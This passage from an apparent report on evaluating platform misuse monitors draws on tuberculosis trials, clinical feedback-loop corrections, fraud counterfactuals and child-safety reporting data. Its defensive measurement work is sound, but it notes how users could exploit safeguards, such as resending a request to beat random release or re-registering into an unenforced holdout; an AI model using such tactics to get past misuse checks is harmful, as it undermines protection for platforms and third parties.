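Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers measure them equally well at the end. Burke, Nliwasa and colleagues (2021), in *Community-based active case-finding interventions for tuberculosis*, had some concerns about who took part in ACT3's final survey and who gave a usable sample. They report that 45% of participants in the screened communities gave sputum, compared with 47% in the others. Dividing the cases by the number of samples instead of participants raises the ratio from 0.56 to 0.59. Elsewhere, they give the shares as 33% and 41%, which would raise the ratio to 0.68. Both adjustments are probably too large, because people who can't produce sputum are less likely to have the disease.

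False positives distort the ratio in the other direction. According to Burke and colleagues, between 61% and 84% of the positive results in ACT3 were true cases, depending on the standard used to check them. If 84% were true cases in the first round, about 62 people per 100,000 were false positives. Subtracting 62 from both groups' rates in the final survey leaves 64 and 164 true cases per 100,000, a ratio of 0.39. Screening would then have cut true prevalence by 61%, not 44%. False positives also distort a platform's comparison of two groups when its labeller is imperfect, because they add about the same amount to both groups' rates and make the groups look more alike.

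The trial also leaves some doubt about whether screening only removed existing cases or also prevented new ones by stopping people from infecting each other. The Woolcock Institute's *A new screening approach for eradicating tuberculosis* reports that 57% fewer people in the screened communities developed the disease in the final year than in the first. Like the 68%, that figure has no comparison group. Results from testing children were mixed. Among those born in 2012, infection was no less common in the screened communities (3.3%) than in the comparison communities (2.6%), although only 41 children in the two groups tested positive. Among those born between 2004 and 2011, infection was half as common in the screened communities, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

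Similarly, bans on a platform may only remove current bad actors, or they may also reduce the number who arrive. If enforcement stops, misuse will return faster where new bad actors have kept arriving at the old rate.

### A trial that found thousands of cases and no reduction

The ZAMSTAR trial, run in 24 communities in Zambia and South Africa between 2006 and 2010, shows that finding cases does not necessarily reduce their number. *Effect of household and community interventions on the burden of tuberculosis* (Ayles, Muyoyeta and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial's two interventions. One used public campaigns and mobile collection points to encourage people to get a quick sputum test, and the other offered tuberculosis and HIV care to households. Some communities got one intervention, some got both and some got neither.

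The final survey found 894 cases among 64,463 adults. Prevalence in communities with the case-finding campaign was 1.09 times that in communities without it (95% interval 0.86 to 1.40). That interval excludes a reduction as large as the one in Vietnam. The household intervention may have helped, since its ratio was 0.82 (95% interval 0.64 to 1.04).

| | ACT3 | ZAMSTAR case-finding campaign |
|---|---|---|
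| How people were reached | Yearly visits to every household | Campaigns and collection points |
| Test | Genetic test | Microscope |
| Comparison communities | Usual care | Clinics with strengthened services |
| Cases found, as a share of the estimated number at the start | 204% | 83% |
| Prevalence compared with no screening or campaign | 0.56 | 1.09 |

*Community-Wide Active Case Finding for Tuberculosis* (Coleman, Lowbridge and colleagues, 2024) attributes the different results to how thoroughly the trials searched. The microscope test used in ZAMSTAR misses many people who have the disease without symptoms. The campaign also found only a quarter of the cases that the test detected in those communities, and ordinary care found the rest. Burke and colleagues likewise describe ZAMSTAR's approach as less intensive, but warn that nobody knows whether this or some local difference explains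 the results. The trials took place nearly ten years apart on different continents.

The comparison groups also differed. Clinic services had improved in every ZAMSTAR community, including those that received neither intervention, so the trial measured only what the campaign added to those improved services. Similarly, if a platform stops banning a group of accounts but still blocks their harmful requests, the comparison measures the effect of adding bans to blocking, not the effect of the whole monitor.

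Horsburgh and colleagues compared eight tuberculosis screening programmes. In the five that clearly reduced the disease, the number of cases found, including those diagnosed through ordinary care, was 124% to 252% of the estimated number at the start. In the other three, it was 69% to 83%. The figure can exceed 100% because new cases keep arising.

A high total of bans is poor evidence that misuse has declined. Suppose spam accounts last three days on average, and a monitor with 60% recall sweeps once a month. In a year it will find about 720% of the initial number of spam accounts, but it will lower the average number active by only about 6%, because new accounts replace the old ones within days. It would therefore be a mistake for a platform to make finding 100% of the initial number its target.

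### Alternating the predictions

Researchers have also designed experiments to detect whether a predictive model is changing its own data. The method that Gower-Winter and colleagues propose for data streams is called CheckerBoard detection, after the pattern it creates. Applied to a spam filter, it would work as follows:

1. The operator picks one feature, such as message length, and divides its range into regions, here short and long messages.
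2. For a set number of messages, the filter treats all short messages as spam and all long ones as legitimate, ignoring the model's own predictions.
3. The filter then swaps the two labels, and it continues to alternate in this way.
4. For each period, the operator compares the first 100 messages with the last 100 to measure how the mix of spam and legitimate messages changed in each region.
5. A statistical test compares the changes that occurred when the labels were right with those that occurred when they were wrong.

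If spam becomes rarer among short messages while the filter blocks them, and rises again once the filter blocks long ones instead, the blocking is almost certainly the cause. If a spam campaign had ended for unrelated reasons, the drop and recovery would not coincide with the operator's changes to the filter.

In simulated streams of 100,000 items where each correct prediction made similar items less common, the method detected this effect in all 50 runs when it was strong, in half of them when it was ten times weaker, and in 4% when it was a hundred times weaker. When there was no effect, the method falsely detected one in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the settings. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they had set the test's significance level at 1%, so a single positive result deserves less confidence than that level suggests.

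Each period has to be long enough for people to react and short enough that outside changes don't interfere. The method also works less well when the ordinary model continues to handle part of the traffic. With one kind of model, detection dropped noticeably when the model handled a quarter of the items, because the population soon finished responding to it and there was no further change for the test to detect. An operator who waits until the hit rate has settled may therefore start the test too late.

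Rare misuse is an even bigger obstacle. On credit card data in which 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, the method failed at every strength of response. This is unsurprising, because about 84% of random samples of 100 such transactions would contain no fraud. Gower-Winter and colleagues have not tested the method on a real system, and using it on one would mean deliberately misclassifying some people.

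### Assigning predictions at random

A simpler experiment randomises the predictions themselves. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, call it an A/B test for outcome performativity, which occurs when a prediction changes the outcome it is meant to predict. A computer randomly assigns each person one of two predictions with equal probability. Once the outcomes are known, the researchers use a standard statistical test, such as chi-squared, to check whether outcomes differ between the groups.

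Random assignment is essential because a hospital model gives high-risk predictions to sicker patients, whose outcomes would be worse even if nobody acted on the predictions. Assigning the predictions at random makes the two groups alike, so a difference in outcomes must come from the predictions or from chance.

Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the number of people needed in each group. If the outcome occurs with probability a₀ after one prediction and a₁ after the other:

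N = 3.841 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] ÷ [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

The constant 3.841 is the value chi-squared must exceed to be significant at the 5% level. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

For any fixed number of people, some effects are too small to detect reliably. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these regions of indistinguishability. If each group has 10,000 accounts and the misuse rate in one of them is 0.10%, the formula gives about 70% as the smallest fall that can be detected reliably. With fewer than about 3,800 accounts per group, even a fall to zero would probably go undetected.

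Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on its pages. They treated the position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full dataset, position affected clicks on men's fashion but not on women's. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sample sizes to measure how often the test detected a difference.

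| Sample size | Men's fashion, difference detected | Women's fashion, difference detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 52.3% | 1.6% |

The women's data are a check on false detections, which stayed below 5%. The check is slightly circular, because the evidence that position had no effect in the women's data came from the same test. A weak effect on a rare outcome is hard to detect. In the men's data, the test missed such an effect nearly half the time, even with 100,000 records.

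The test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in a similar way. If a warning makes casual offenders stop but provokes determined ones into offending more, the two effects can cancel out and the test will detect neither. Delayed outcomes and labelling mistakes can also distort its result.

For a misuse monitor, the outcome must be later behaviour, such as whether an account is still misusing the service a month after the decision. Assigning the predictions at random would also mean acting against innocent users, which no platform could justify. But the formula applies to any comparison between two random groups, including one where the platform only withholds action.

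### How many accounts a comparison needs

Suppose a platform leaves one random group of accounts without enforcement, and 0.10% of them are misusing the service six months later. Among accounts under the usual enforcement, the share is 0.05%. The formula gives:

3.841 × [2 × 0.0015 − 0.0015²] ÷ [2 × 0.0005²] ≈ 23,000

The platform would need about 23,000 accounts in each group, with about 23 cases in one group and 11 or 12 in the other.

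A group of that size would give the platform only about an even chance of detecting the difference. The formula finds the size at which a typical result just reaches the significance threshold, so about half of all results will fall below it by chance. To detect the difference 80% of the time, the platform needs about twice as many accounts.

| Misuse without enforcement | Misuse with enforcement | Accounts per group, even odds | Accounts per group, 80% chance |
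|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2,300 | 4,700 |
| 0.10% | 0.05% | 23,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.10% | 0.08% | 173,000 | 353,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 230,000 | 471,000 |

These figures are for a platform that labels every account in both groups correctly. Weighted sampling, as Pinterest does it, can reduce the number of labels needed, but the groups must still contain enough cases.

A narrower experiment needs far fewer accounts. The platform can randomise only the accounts that its monitor has flagged and its reviewers have confirmed, warning some at once and others later. If half of those not yet warned are still misusing the service after a month, compared with a quarter of those warned, about 60 accounts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This experiment measures the effect of a warning on people the monitor can catch, but gives no information about people the monitor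 misses or the total amount of misuse on the platform.

### What a holdout on a platform can isolate

A holdout is a randomly chosen group for which the intervention is withheld, delayed or reduced. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, describes a medical holdout in which some patients receive standard care whatever the model predicts. Their outcomes provide retraining data that the model has not influenced.

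A platform can run the monitor on the holdout without acting on the results. Misuse in the holdout then follows the trend it would have followed without enforcement, provided that neither group affects the other. If misuse falls from 10 to 8 per 1,000 accounts in the holdout and from 10 to 4 under the usual enforcement, the background decline is 20%. Enforcement has then halved the misuse that would otherwise have remained.

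The holdout can also help separate loss of recall from selective removal. In the earlier example with equal numbers of careless and careful bad actors, one round of bans reduced the monitor's recall from 55% to 28%. In a holdout, the careless ones are still there, so recall should stay at 55%. If it drops there too, selective removal can't be the reason.

The table shows the pattern each explanation would produce some months into an experiment. It compares audited prevalence with its level before the change, and recall with its earlier value.

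| What changed | Prevalence under usual enforcement | Prevalence in the holdout | Recall in the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans removed bad actors | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Misuse declined for outside reasons | Falls | Falls | Stays the same |
| News of the bans deterred people in both groups | Falls | Falls | Stays the same |
| A fault lowered the monitor's recall | Rises | Stays the same | Falls |
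| Bad actors in both groups learned to evade the monitor | Rises | Stays the same | Falls |

A holdout of individual accounts isolates the effect of acting on particular people, including any deterrence from a warning they receive. It can't separate wider deterrence from a background decline, because people in the holdout don't know they are exempt, and reading about bans can deter them too. It also can't distinguish a fault in the monitor from widespread adaptation, so the operator needs to replay old cases through the monitor to tell them apart.

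The experiment also has to last long enough. On the imaginary platform with monthly sweeps and 60% recall, misuse is 51% lower than in the holdout just before the second sweep and eventually 77% lower, so a short experiment would understate the effect of enforcement. A short experiment can also overstate the effect if people later find a way around the enforcement, as some scrapers on Instagram seem to have done with Meta's warning.

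Leaving known offenders active allows them to do more harm, which is unacceptable for some kinds of misuse, as the next section discusses. In a holdout of 47,000 accounts with a misuse rate of 0.10%, about 47 offenders would remain active.

### Movement into the unprotected group

Bad actors on a platform have a strong incentive to look for accounts that nobody bans, whereas tuberculosis patients in Vietnam had no reason to move to an unscreened village to avoid a test.

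Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 10,000 of them run by bad actors, and puts a random tenth of all accounts in the holdout. That leaves 1,000 bad actors in the holdout and 9,000 outside it. The platform then bans 4,500 of the 9,000. If none of them return, comparing the two groups correctly shows that enforcement halved misuse, from 10 to 5 bad actors per 1,000 accounts.

Now suppose a fifth of the banned users, 900 people, open new accounts until one of them lands in the holdout. The holdout then contains 1,900 bad actors, or about 19 per 1,000 accounts, while the rate elsewhere is still about 5. The number of bad actors on the platform has fallen by 36%, from 10,000 to 6,400, but comparing the two rates would suggest that enforcement achieved a reduction of nearly three-quarters.

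A smaller holdout exposes fewer people to misuse but makes this distortion worse. If the holdout were 1% of accounts and the same share of banned users got into it, its misuse rate would be about 99 per 1,000, and enforcement would appear to have cut misuse by 95%. A banned user would have to open 100 new accounts on average to get in, instead of ten, which might discourage a person but not a program that opens accounts automatically.

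The simplest safeguard is to limit the holdout to accounts that existed when the experiment began. Bad actors could still buy or steal those accounts, so an unusual number of ownership changes would be a warning sign. The platform can also assign people instead of accounts, using payment details or devices to keep returning users in their original group. It should then count each user's misuse in that group, whichever account it comes from.

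### Shared knowledge and displacement

Information can spread between the groups even if nobody moves from one to the other. If news of the bans lowers misuse in the holdout from 10 to 8 per 1,000, while the bans and the news together lower it from 10 to 5 in the other group, comparing the two groups gives a reduction of 38% instead of the true 50%. Tips on evasion can spread in the same way and lower the monitor's recall in both groups.

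A platform can reduce spillover by randomising whole communities that have little contact with each other, such as language groups or separate forums. ACT3 randomised villages, though Horsburgh and colleagues still suspect some spillover.

Randomising communities can also make the result less precise, because people in the same community tend to be alike. A simple calculation that treats everyone in ACT3 as separately randomised gives an interval of 0.40 to 0.78, the same as the published one, so the trial lost almost no precision by randomising 120 small communities. ZAMSTAR had only 24 communities, and its published interval for the case-finding campaign, before adjustment for other differences, is nearly three times as wide as the same calculation suggests. A platform that randomised a dozen countries could have millions of users in its experiment and still get a very imprecise result.

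Displacement to other services is harder to deal with, because a holdout measures misuse only on the platform that runs it, and a banned fraudster may move to a competitor. If enforcement removes half of a platform's bad actors and half of those continue elsewhere, the holdout will show a 50% reduction, but the total number of bad actors will fall by only 25%. The platform's own records would look the same if everyone it removed had stopped. To find out how many moved, the platform would need other companies to check whether its banned users, or their payment details or devices, later appeared on those companies' services, and to do the same check for users in the holdout.

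## What can be corrected when no one may be left without the intervention?

Some harms are so severe that no operator could justify a holdout, which leaves a random group of people without protection. The operator must then act on every flag and try to correct the records for the effects of those actions. Most correction methods come from medicine, where a useful warning changes the outcome it predicts.

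### How acting on a prediction changes its label

As in the sepsis example, an intervention that works makes a correct flag look like a false alarm, and the more often it works, the more correct flags look wrong. A payment company that blocks a stolen card never receives the complaint that would have proved the fraud, and a blocked request for malware never leads to an attack.

A hospital still records an outcome for a treated patient, although treatment changes that label, whereas a blocked payment has no label because nobody sees what it would have led to. A misuse monitor avoids both problems if its reviewers judge the request itself, which they can still read after it is blocked. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a medical counterpart, in which experts judge how cardiac arrest patients would have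 recovered when treatment decisions prevented anyone from observing the outcome.

Ansari and colleagues used a published model and its patient records to test how much treatment can distort a model's measured performance. Whenever the model had flagged an untreated patient, they changed the record to "treated" with a set probability. If that patient had fallen ill, they changed the outcome to "well" with another set probability, which represented how often treatment works. The model's predictions stayed the same, but as both probabilities approached 1, its AUROC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. It fell because the patients still recorded as ill were by then mostly those the model had given low scores.

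### Subtracting the effect of treatment

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients would fall ill without a warning tool. The tool flags 2,000 patients, including 600 of the 1,000, so its recall is 60% and its precision is 30%. The flags lead staff to treat more patients, which prevents 300 of the 600 illnesses. The records now contain 300 illnesses among flagged patients and 400 among the rest, for an apparent recall of 43% and precision of 15%.

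Ansari and colleagues correct such figures with an estimate of E, the change in the overall illness rate that the tool caused. Here E is −3 percentage points. If D is the share of all patients who fall ill, U the share who fall ill without a flag, and A the share flagged, then:

recall = 1 − U ÷ (D − E) = 1 − 4% ÷ (7% + 3%) = 60%

precision = apparent precision − E ÷ A = 15% + 3% ÷ 20% = 30%

Nobody can observe E, so they estimate it from the treatment's effect and from how much more often staff now give it:

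E = effect of treatment × share treated now − effect of treatment × share treated before launch

If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points, and the share treated has risen from 5% to 20%, E is −3 points.

Ansari and colleagues tested the correction on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. In this simulation, extra treatment distorted recall by about 40% and precision by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, even when another new test also led clinicians to treat more patients.

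The correction assumes that the tool affects treatment only through its flags, and outcomes only through treatment. It also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient. The hardest assumption to defend is that the records contain everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and no check on the records can rule out an omission. Doctors often treat the sickest patients first, which makes a treatment look less effective than it is if the records don't fully capture how sick those patients were. If the estimated effect in the example were 15 points instead of 20, the corrected precision would be 26% and the corrected recall 57%.

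An investigator could skip the treatment model by assuming that the illness rate would have stayed at its pre-launch level without the tool. For a misuse monitor, the same assumption would rule out a background change in the prevalence of misuse, which is one of the explanations under investigation.

### When a worse score is good news

A fall in measured accuracy can be a sign that a tool is helping. Suppose that, without treatment, half of a hospital's patients are high-risk, with a 40% chance of falling ill, and the rest have a 10% chance. A model that tells the two groups apart has an AUROC of 0.70. If the hospital starts treating the high-risk group and lowers its risk to 20%, the model's AUROC drops to 0.60. If the treatment instead raised that group's risk to 60%, the AUROC would rise to 0.77.

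*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* gives three conditions for this reasoning to hold: the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, it now uses the model to divide patients into two groups that it treats differently, and the mix of patients stays the same. The earlier policy matters because it determines which group's treatment changes. If the hospital used to treat everyone and no longer treats the low-risk group, a fall in AUROC means the change has harmed those patients.

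The same paper proves that if a model's predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after deployment, then using the model has not changed outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only in cases where treatment has no effect.

When a monitor is judged by later events, a drop in AUROC after launch therefore can't be used to tell success from failure. The drop isn't good evidence of success either, because a broken data feed or a change in the mix of users also lowers AUROC.

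### Six procedures for detecting a failing model

Estimating accuracy once is easier than noticing promptly when it changes. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. A clinician sees the prediction and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment. Each procedure pairs one of three criteria with one of two data sources: ordinary records, in which clinicians choose who gets follow-up, or data from patients whom a computer assigns to follow-up with known probabilities.

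| What the procedure tests | Assumptions with ordinary records | Assumptions with random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk and low-risk predictions are right often enough on average | Clinicians' choices depend only on recorded information; every kind of patient has some chance of either option | Every kind of patient has some chance of either option |
| The same, within each of several chosen groups | As above | As above |
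| Predicted risks are not too extreme in any group | Clinicians' choices depend only on recorded information | None |

With ordinary records, the first two criteria also require a preliminary period to learn how clinicians respond to the model.

In the simulations, the link between patients' characteristics and readmission changed suddenly after 500 patients. The change affected either all patients or a subgroup, altered risks by 10 or 20 percentage points, and applied either to patients with follow-up or to those without. Feng and colleagues set every procedure to raise a false alarm in at most 10% of runs of 4,000 patients.

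Testing for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful of the methods that allowed for treatment. Its advantage tended to grow when the change was small or affected few patients. Which of the other two criteria came second depended on how widespread the change was and whether it fell within a group chosen in advance. A naive procedure that ignored treatment was the fastest when the whole population changed, though partly because apparent precision had already dropped at launch. In other settings it could be among the slowest.

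Random assignment helped less than one might expect. It sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, the less common option, but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up. It made little difference to the test of extreme predictions. The randomisation was weak, however, because the computer was still more likely to assign whatever the model recommended.

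The test of extreme predictions can raise an alarm over a small group for which the model was wrong from the start, so an alarm doesn't prove that anything has changed.

An earlier paper by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, tests a method that follows only untreated patients, whose outcomes nobody has altered. These patients are unrepresentative, but the method still detects change if the resulting bias stays constant. In simulations where clinicians treated nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk and the change was concentrated among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later. A monitor that blocks everything above its threshold is an extreme version of this, because it leaves no untreated cases above that threshold.

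### When blocking removes the label

The payments company Stripe nearly blamed adapting fraudsters for a problem that its own fraud model had created. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes how Stripe retrained the model on newer data, using the same features and method as a year earlier, and the new model did much worse in tests. Manapat agrees that fraudsters adapt, but the main cause was the old model's blocking. Stripe had outcomes only for payments it had allowed, so most of the obvious fraud was missing from the new data.

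Stripe's remedy was to randomly let through a few of the payments it would have blocked. In Manapat's invented example, a model scores a million payments from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 50. Of the 900,000 payments below that score, 10,000 are fraudulent. The company lets through 5% of the 100,000 above it, and 4,000 of those 5,000 are fraudulent. Each of those 4,000 counts as 20 because the company let through only one in 20, so the model flagged about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. Without this weighting, recall would appear to be 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%.

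Manapat recommends letting through a larger share of payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. A risk team might deliberately allow $10,000 of fraud a month. The company can pay for those losses, but no amount of money could make up for the harm that might result from letting through requests for help with a biological weapon.

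If the company let none of the 100,000 blocked payments through, it could still calculate a range for recall. If it knew nothing about those payments, the range would be 0% to 91%. If reviewers were sure that at least half were fraudulent, the range would narrow to 83% to 91%, which may be all that an operator needs. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo use similar bounds to retrain a model when some labels are missing in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026). They prove that the retrained model stays within a limited distance of the one that full labels would have produced, and that narrower bounds reduce this distance. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a range may also be the best result available when the person who decides which cases receive labels knows more than the records contain.

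Randomising is easier to defend when it was never possible to check every case. Insurers, for example, investigate only some claims. In simulations reported in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025), always investigating the most suspicious claims could leave the insurer with a permanently wrong model. Choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious ones, appeared to correct the model.

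### What an operator can vary safely

Ansari and colleagues warn that once clinicians rely on a tool, withholding its output for randomly chosen patients may put those patients at risk. On a platform, the risk falls on third parties who never agreed to take part. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, point out that exempting some users from moderation exposes other people to harmful content, and that malicious users could exploit the exemption.

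But an operator can block every harmful request it detects and randomise only what happens to the account afterwards. This still carries a risk, because an account that stays open may later send a harmful request that the monitor misses.

| Design | What it can isolate | What it leaves confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | Depletion, until every group is covered | Adaptation with selective removal |
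| Random timing of the response | Short-term depletion among flagged accounts | Lasting departure with a return under another name |
| Random strength of the response | Adaptation to visible penalties, and the extra depletion from stronger ones | Learning with the departure of careless users |
| Randomisation near the threshold | Depletion among borderline cases | All three causes among high-scoring and missed cases |
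| Second monitor that only records | Lost recall in the main monitor | A fault with adaptation, and depletion with tricks that fool both monitors |

In a staggered rollout, the operator launches the intervention in one group after another, in random order, until everyone has it. A background decline in misuse or a fault in shared software affects all groups on the same date, while depletion begins in each group on its own launch date. Adaptation and selective removal both develop after each launch, so launch dates can't separate them, and an evasion trick that spreads quickly between groups can look like a fault. The delay for later groups can be short, because on the imaginary platform with monthly sweeps, most of the eventual drop in misuse comes within the first month.

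Staggering the rollout is easiest to justify at first launch, when there is no existing protection to take away. Gower-Winter and Krempl designed their A/B test so that researchers can run it at the same stage, while collecting labels and before training a model. Once a monitor is in use, staggering can test only an addition to it.

A platform could randomise the timing of suspensions by blocking a request at once but waiting a randomly chosen one to ten days before suspending the account. Comparing accounts already suspended with those still waiting would show how much misuse suspension stops. Human moderators create such delays by accident, and earlier researchers used them to study the effects of moderation. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that relying on accidental delays doesn't work for automated systems, which act immediately. A platform would have to add the delay on purpose.

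Varying the strength of the response can provide evidence of adaptation. Suppose a platform blocks harmful requests from two random groups but tells only one group why. If an audit later finds that the monitor catches a smaller share of misuse in the informed group, the explanation may have taught people to evade it. The share could also fall because the users who were easiest to catch dropped out of that group, so the platform should check whether individual users changed their methods.

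### Borderline cases

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied Facebook's moderation of threats and incitement without withholding any intervention. A classifier gives each comment a score from 0 to 1. Facebook hides comments above one threshold and deletes those above a higher one, and it also warns their authors. The study used a regression discontinuity design. Comments just below a threshold should resemble those just above it, so a jump in later behaviour at the threshold suggests that the intervention had an effect.

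The researchers had data on 412 million comments from the summer of 2022 and compared those scoring within 0.05 of a threshold. Deletion reduced later rule-breaking, even by other participants, in threads with up to 20 earlier comments. Users whose comments Facebook had deleted gradually went back to posting as often as before but continued to break the rules less. Hiding had small and statistically insignificant effects.

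Deletion seems to have deterred people, but the researchers measured rule-breaking by how often Facebook hid or deleted later comments. Without a random audit of those comments, the result would have looked the same if users had learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed. The estimates also apply only to comments near the thresholds and may not hold for the worst offenders.

People who know roughly where a threshold lies can also stay just below it, so those on either side are no longer comparable. A tie-breaker design prevents this by randomising the response within a middle band, while everyone above the band gets the response and nobody below it does. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) shows that a wider band gives more precise estimates but gives up more of the short-term benefit of treating those who rank highest. For a platform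 that bans accounts scoring above 80, the band might run from 75 to 85. The platform would then ban some accounts scoring below 80 and spare some scoring above it, so a reversible restriction would be fairer than a ban.

### A second monitor that only records

An operator can also run a second detector on the same traffic without acting on its flags. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a similar arrangement for AI that reads medical scans, with five independent submodels running beside the main model. The radiologist uses how closely they agree with the main model to judge how far to trust its output.

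Suppose the main monitor finds 600 cases and the recording monitor finds 400. If half of the cases disappear, the counts drop to 300 and 200. If only the main monitor loses half its recall, the counts are 300 and 400 at first, and the recording monitor's count then rises as missed cases build up. Depletion alone can't explain this second pattern, but either a fault in the main monitor or a trick that evades it could. A trick that halves both monitors' recall gives 300 and 200, just like depletion.

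Bad actors can't easily test their tricks against a second monitor that only records and never responds, so it may stay useful for longer. That advantage is hard to preserve when the harm is severe, because the company will have to act if reviewers confirm a serious case that only this monitor found, and each action gives bad actors a clue about what it can detect.

### Where adversaries break the clinical methods

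The clinical corrections rely on information that platforms usually lack. A hospital eventually learns which unflagged patients fell ill, so it can calculate U, the share who fall ill without a flag. Unflagged misuse often leaves no record, so a platform needs a random audit before it can use the formula.

When other things have changed, Ansari and colleagues replace the current illness rate among unflagged patients with the rate from before launch. If adversaries are adapting, this can hide a fall in recall. Suppose the 10,000 patients in the earlier example are accounts instead, and 200 of the 600 flagged bad actors find a disguise that gets them past the monitor. True recall drops from 60% to 40%, but the formula with the old rate gives 59%.

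Other clinical assumptions fail for similar reasons. The method that follows only untreated patients needs its bias to stay constant, but bad actors change who remains untreated when they learn to avoid a flag. Valdrighi and colleagues narrow their bounds with labels from earlier rounds, which works only if people with the same features are about as likely to be true cases as before. That likelihood changes when spammers copy the style of ordinary users. The assumption that an intervention affects only the person who receives it usually holds for patients, but it fails when a ban warns a whole forum.

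The lesson about altered labels does carry over. So do checks that need no outcome labels, because a broken data feed looks the same whether or not anyone is trying to evade the monitor. Kopanitsa recommends using signals such as missing data for early warning and outcomes for confirmation.

Random release with weights, as at Stripe, also remains usable if bad actors can't exploit the randomness. If a system lets through 5% of flagged requests and makes a new draw each time, someone who sends the same request 14 times has a better than even chance of getting it through. The operator can prevent this by making one draw per person and applying it to every later attempt.

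## What do the public records of deployed monitors show?

Outsiders can't replay old cases through a company's monitor or have the company set up a holdout, so they have to rely on what companies and public bodies publish, which is mostly counts of hits. Several of those counts have changed sharply in recent years, and in some cases the published data rule out at least one explanation for the change.

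### The fall in CyberTipline reports

The largest public record comes from the CyberTipline, through which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. US law requires companies to report such material when they become aware of it. Because their users live all over the world, 77% of the reports in NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* involve uploads from outside the United States. Companies find much of the material by hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of each image and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal images.

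The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%. Part of the fall occurred because companies had begun to bundle many tips about one viral incident into a single report. Counted by incident, NCMEC's 2024 total was 29.2 million. Bundling accounts for 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop, leaving a fall of 19%.

NCMEC considers encryption the most likely reason for the rest. When a service encrypts messages end to end, only the sender and the recipient can read them, so the company can't scan them on its servers. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* specifically names Meta's adoption of end-to-end encryption. Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp sent more reports than any other platforms that year.

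The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) divides figures for the European Union by type of service, and these figures fit this explanation. The row for other services is the total minus the first two rows.

| NCMEC reports concerning the EU | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, messaging and email | 1,015,200 | 831,700 | 344,200 | −59% |
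| Social media and online gaming | 325,800 | 351,700 | 393,500 | +12% |
| Other services | 162,400 | 160,500 | 213,100 | +33% |
| Total | 1,503,400 | 1,343,900 | 950,800 | −29% |

The whole fall in reports came from messaging and email, the services where encryption was spreading. A general decline in abuse should have reduced reports on every kind of service, so a shrinking target population is an unlikely explanation. The monitor probably lost access to part of the traffic.

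However, the table can't show how much of the fall encryption caused. Viral images often spread through private messages, so bundling may have reduced the messaging figure more than the others. Some offenders may also have moved to encrypted apps because those apps are harder to scan, which would be adaptation. Separating these explanations would require incident counts for each service and the date it turned on encryption.

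The fall was also uneven across countries. Between 2023 and 2024, reports concerning France halved, while those concerning Germany rose by 14%. Worldwide, referrals about abuse images fell by about 24% from the first half of 2024 to the second, but rose in 88 countries and territories and fell in 91. A change at a few large platforms could produce this pattern, since their popularity varies by country. NCMEC offers no definitive explanation for the change in any particular country.

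Two other sources show no sign of a decline in abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that gets abuse material removed from the web. According to its *EU Failure on Child Safety*, IWF analysts confirmed 312,030 reports of such material in 2025, 7% more than the year before. Reports to the CyberTipline directly from victims more than doubled in 2025, to over 5,700. These victim reports resemble interval cases. But the IWF number also depends on how hard analysts search, and the CyberTipline number on how many victims know where to report. Neither measures what people send in private messages.

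### A rise that came from new kinds of report

In 2025 the CyberTipline total rose by 4%, to 21.3 million reports. NCMEC attributes more than 1.1 million of them to Amazon AI Services, which found suspected abuse images while scanning AI training data. These reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. Reports involving generative AI numbered only 67,000 in 2024, so nearly all of Amazon's were additional to the previous year's volume. Without them, the total would have fallen slightly, to about 20.2 million.

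Since May 2024, the REPORT Act has required US companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, as they already had to do for abuse images. In 2025, trafficking reports rose 323% and enticement reports rose 158%. NCMEC says the law influenced both increases and that the trafficking figures are starting to give a more realistic picture of a crime that had gone unreported.

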